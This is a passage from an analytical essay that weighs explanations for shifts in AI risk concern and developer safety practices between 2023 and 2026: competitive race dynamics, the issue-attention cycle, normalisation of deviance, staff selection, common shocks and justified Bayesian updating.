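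The companies can become much more worried without slowing down. If they believe the risk is 45% if one company races and 55% if both do, racing alone is still worth slightly more to a company than slowing down together (49.5 against 45). If they believe the risks are 60% and 70%, racing alone is worth only 36. Each company would then slow down if it trusted the other to do so, but would still race if it didn't. This is a trust dilemma, and some scholars cited in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) already see the race between countries as one.

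*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar result with a more realistic model, in which two companies watch each other's progress and can change speed at any time. If the risk of disaster is low, the only stable outcome is a race. At intermediate risk, the companies may race or hold back, and at high risk racing is no longer stable. Holding back is harder if companies can hide their progress, because a company that starts racing can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. The model assumes that companies care only about profit. If they also cared about the victims of a disaster, they would have more reason to hold back.

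If competition is the main cause, developers would loosen their safety measures as rivals catch up, even if their own staff are no less worried. They would slow down only when the danger looks very large or a rule binds all developers. The table supports this for 2024–25, when developers' actions on safety weakened but researchers' concern did not. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also made some of their safety promises depend on what rivals did, and Anthropic did the same in February 2026.

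Developers' public statements also fit the example. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September 2026. The two companies in the example would also endorse a slower pace, since both prefer a joint slowdown, but they would keep racing until they had one.

A developer that slows down alone can also lose a lot of money. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic agreed to buy up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of these commitments last for years.

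Competition explains pauses by single companies less well. Anthropic postponed pretraining in November without waiting for its rivals, though UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued, so the delay set the company back less.

Such a pause may do little for safety. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), rivals only partly match one company's slowdown. Three racing companies get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common limit on the computing power they use to improve their models would stretch this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. Requiring every company to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, instead of 5%, would cut the risk only to 54%. Gan took the 18 months and the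 75% from a scenario, so these numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. He expects that the White House accord will not slow the race, since it provides for audits but sets no limit on speed.

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, describing the same dilemma for governments: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes the premise, estimating that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models. An American slowdown would therefore slow them too, and the United States would lose less of its lead than Bessent fears.

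It is also possible that developers don't really want a joint slowdown. According to Axios, the New York politician Alex Bores pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. This casts some doubt on OpenAI's stated support for common rules, but audits don't set a limit on how fast companies develop AI, so OpenAI could consistently oppose them and still want a joint slowdown.

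Researchers face a smaller version of the problem, because one person who stops work hardly slows the race. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* suggests that researchers pledge to stop improving AI for some months, but only if enough colleagues at every frontier developer do the same. Without such a pledge, many researchers could be worried while their companies carried on as before.

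### The issue-attention cycle

Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, argued that public attention to most major domestic problems in the United States rises and falls in a cycle. A problem suddenly becomes prominent and stays so for a short time. People then discover what significant progress would cost, and the problem fades from view, still largely unsolved.

Anthony Downs based the cycle on his impressions of environmental politics. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) looked for it in 2,071 changes to the organisation of the US federal government between 1933 and 1982. Most policy areas had a clear peak of activity during or just after the peak of public concern. Activity then declined, but not to its old level. In five areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, activity averaged 66% higher after the peak decade than before it.

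The public should therefore lose interest first, while governments continue to run the agencies and enforce the laws they created when concern was at its peak. This fits some of what happened after 2023. Americans' fear of extinction from AI had fallen ten points by late 2024. The EU adopted its rules for general-purpose AI that year and gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, long after the first wave of alarm.

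The share of American adults with general concern about AI, however, has stayed at about half since 2023. This is compatible with Downs's cycle, which describes attention, because people can hold an opinion for years without thinking about it much. A bigger problem for the cycle is that few voters had paid anything for AI safety by late 2024, so discovering its cost is unlikely to be why their fear faded. They may have got used to chatbots. The cycle also doesn't explain why fear of extinction began to recover in early 2025, over a year before the Hugging Face incident. A change of president is a simpler explanation for the American government's retreat in 2025.

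The autumn of 2026 will be a better test of whether Downs was right. If he was, attention will fade once people see the drawbacks of a slowdown, such as lost investment or delayed medicines, but any new regulator should remain.

### Normalisation of deviance

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how this happened. Rubber seals called O-rings, which kept hot gas inside the booster rockets, had caused problems on earlier flights, but the shuttle returned each time, so NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. Engineers at the company that built the boosters advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the shuttle took off at 36°F (2°C).

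The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA had consistently followed its own procedures, although she had expected to find that managers had knowingly broken the rules. In a passage quoted in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, she wrote that engineers and managers had together developed, over several years, a view of the situation that let them carry on "as if nothing was wrong". She called this process the normalisation of deviance.

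*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers work under similar conditions. Each model that a company releases without disaster makes it harder to argue for stricter tests of the next one. Eventually the people who want to delay a release have to prove that it is dangerous, when its supporters should have to prove that it is safe.

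If this is happening, we would expect safety practices inside companies to loosen gradually while nothing goes badly wrong, then tighten abruptly after an accident. Outsiders wouldn't necessarily become less worried, because they don't take part in the daily decisions. The row for developers' actions fits this pattern: OpenAI cut testing time from months to days by 2025, and tightened its controls after July 2026.

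Events at OpenAI in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in were even more like those at NASA, because what one team had noticed didn't fully reach the managers who let the tests resume. Barkett and colleagues call it *structural secrecy* when a company's divisions and hierarchy keep a warning from the people who could act on it.

Normalisation is a weaker explanation for the changes in written rules. Anthropic announced and defended its decision to make its pause pledge conditional, whereas NASA's standards slipped without anyone deciding to lower them. Developers also tightened some rules during the same years.

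Barkett and colleagues suggest a way to tell whether companies are normalising risk or learning. If they are normalising risk, their rules should become more permissive after moves by competitors. If they are learning, their revisions should follow new information about safety and make thresholds stricter or more precise. Developers' revisions since 2024 include examples of both. OpenAI's clause about rivals fits the first pattern, and Google DeepMind's new threshold for manipulation fits the second, though Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that fitting a pattern doesn't prove the explanation.

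### Selection

Hiring and departures can lower a group's average concern even if nobody changes their mind. This composition effect should be fastest in rapidly growing companies and hardly noticeable among the public. It should also be slow to reverse, since a company can't replace most of its staff in a few weeks.

Selection is consistent with what happened at OpenAI in 2024, when several of its most worried researchers left and its commitment to safety weakened. It can't explain the summer of 2026, when developers tightened their rules within weeks, with largely the same staff. Fast hiring also doesn't have to erode commitment. Anthropic seems to have more than doubled its staff in a year, so most of its employees were probably new when it announced the longest delay of any developer.

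The effect of selection also depends on who makes the decisions. Sam Altman ran OpenAI and Dario Amodei ran Anthropic in both 2023 and 2026, so new employees could change what these companies did only by influencing their leaders, for example by not objecting to a rushed release where earlier employees might have.

### A common shock

A single event can change views in every group if everyone learns of it at about the same time, as happened with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In the following year, public concern rose, governments held their first AI safety summit and developers wrote their first safety frameworks, but researchers' median estimate of extinction-level risk stayed the same. Researchers already knew what such models could do, so ChatGPT may have surprised them less, though they did come to expect high-level machine intelligence more than a decade sooner.

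The Hugging Face incident had a more uneven effect, with developers reacting most. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) observed that by August the frontier seemed "sort of paused", even though nobody had signed a formal agreement. He compared it to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. But the share of Americans who expected AI to do them more harm than good was no higher in September than in March, and the Trump administration still opposed a slowdown.

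Other shocks also came within about two months of the incident. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and announced that it had built an "automated research intern", Jacob Coxon resigned, and Amodei called for a slowdown. Some of these events were reactions to earlier ones, so the autumn's changes may be due more to a chain of events than to any single one.

By late November the effect on releases was fading. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, OpenAI had released two new models but had also proposed a technical measure of progress that could help companies coordinate their pace.

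### When lower concern is justified

A decline in concern need not be a failure, because people may have learnt something that makes the danger less likely. Suppose that in 2023 someone sees a 20% chance that AI is dangerous in a particular way. If it is, she expects a 50% chance of a visible accident by 2025. If it isn't, there will be no such accident. When 2025 ends without one, she should lower her estimate to

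$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 1} \approx 11\%.$$

Her concern has almost halved, for a good reason. But if she thinks the danger would appear only in much more capable models, she might expect just a 5% chance of an accident by 2025 even if she is right. Two years without an accident should then lower her estimate only to about 19%.

The fear that AI-generated misinformation would disrupt the 2024 elections could be tested that year, so it was reasonable to worry less when the effect turned out to be small. Years without major harm are much weaker evidence about whether people could control superhuman AI, because no such AI existed. Before the Challenger disaster, NASA made the mistake of taking comfort from earlier flights, even though they had launched in warmer weather.

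Better knowledge probably does not explain the fall in Americans' fear of extinction by late 2024. AI researchers, who presumably knew more about the technology, did not lower their estimates over roughly the same period. Reported incidents were also rising. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm and near misses, recorded 168 incidents in 2023, 281 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. However, more people were using AI each year, so the risk per user may have fallen.

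Learning is a more plausible explanation for some changes at developers. For example, automated tests can replace some of the slow manual work that OpenAI did on GPT-4. Barkett and colleagues also acknowledge that AI developers are much more aware of their risks than NASA was, and that the major ones employ substantial safety teams.

### Explanations that the data cannot separate

Competition and the normalisation of deviance both predict that developers will take more risks under commercial pressure. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which the unsafe choice pays more in every round, but each unsafe choice adds to the risk that the leading company loses everything. If a company made that choice ten times in a row, an outsider couldn't tell whether its managers had accepted the danger or stopped noticing it. The test that Barkett and colleagues propose wouldn't settle this,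 because competition also predicts that companies will loosen their rules after a rival's move. Internal records of what managers believed at the time might settle the question.

Selection is equally hard to distinguish from changes of mind, because nobody has published a survey that follows the same employees of a frontier developer over several years. The data also can't show whether the public worried less about extinction in 2024 because people had lost interest or because they had weighed the evidence. Finding out would have required surveying the same people repeatedly and asking for their reasons.

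The pauses of 2026 also have two possible explanations. Managers may have become more worried, or slowing down may have become less risky for each company because its rivals were under the same pressure. Anthropic's delay is stronger evidence of increased worry than the other pauses, because OpenAI released new models in the month Anthropic had planned to start training.
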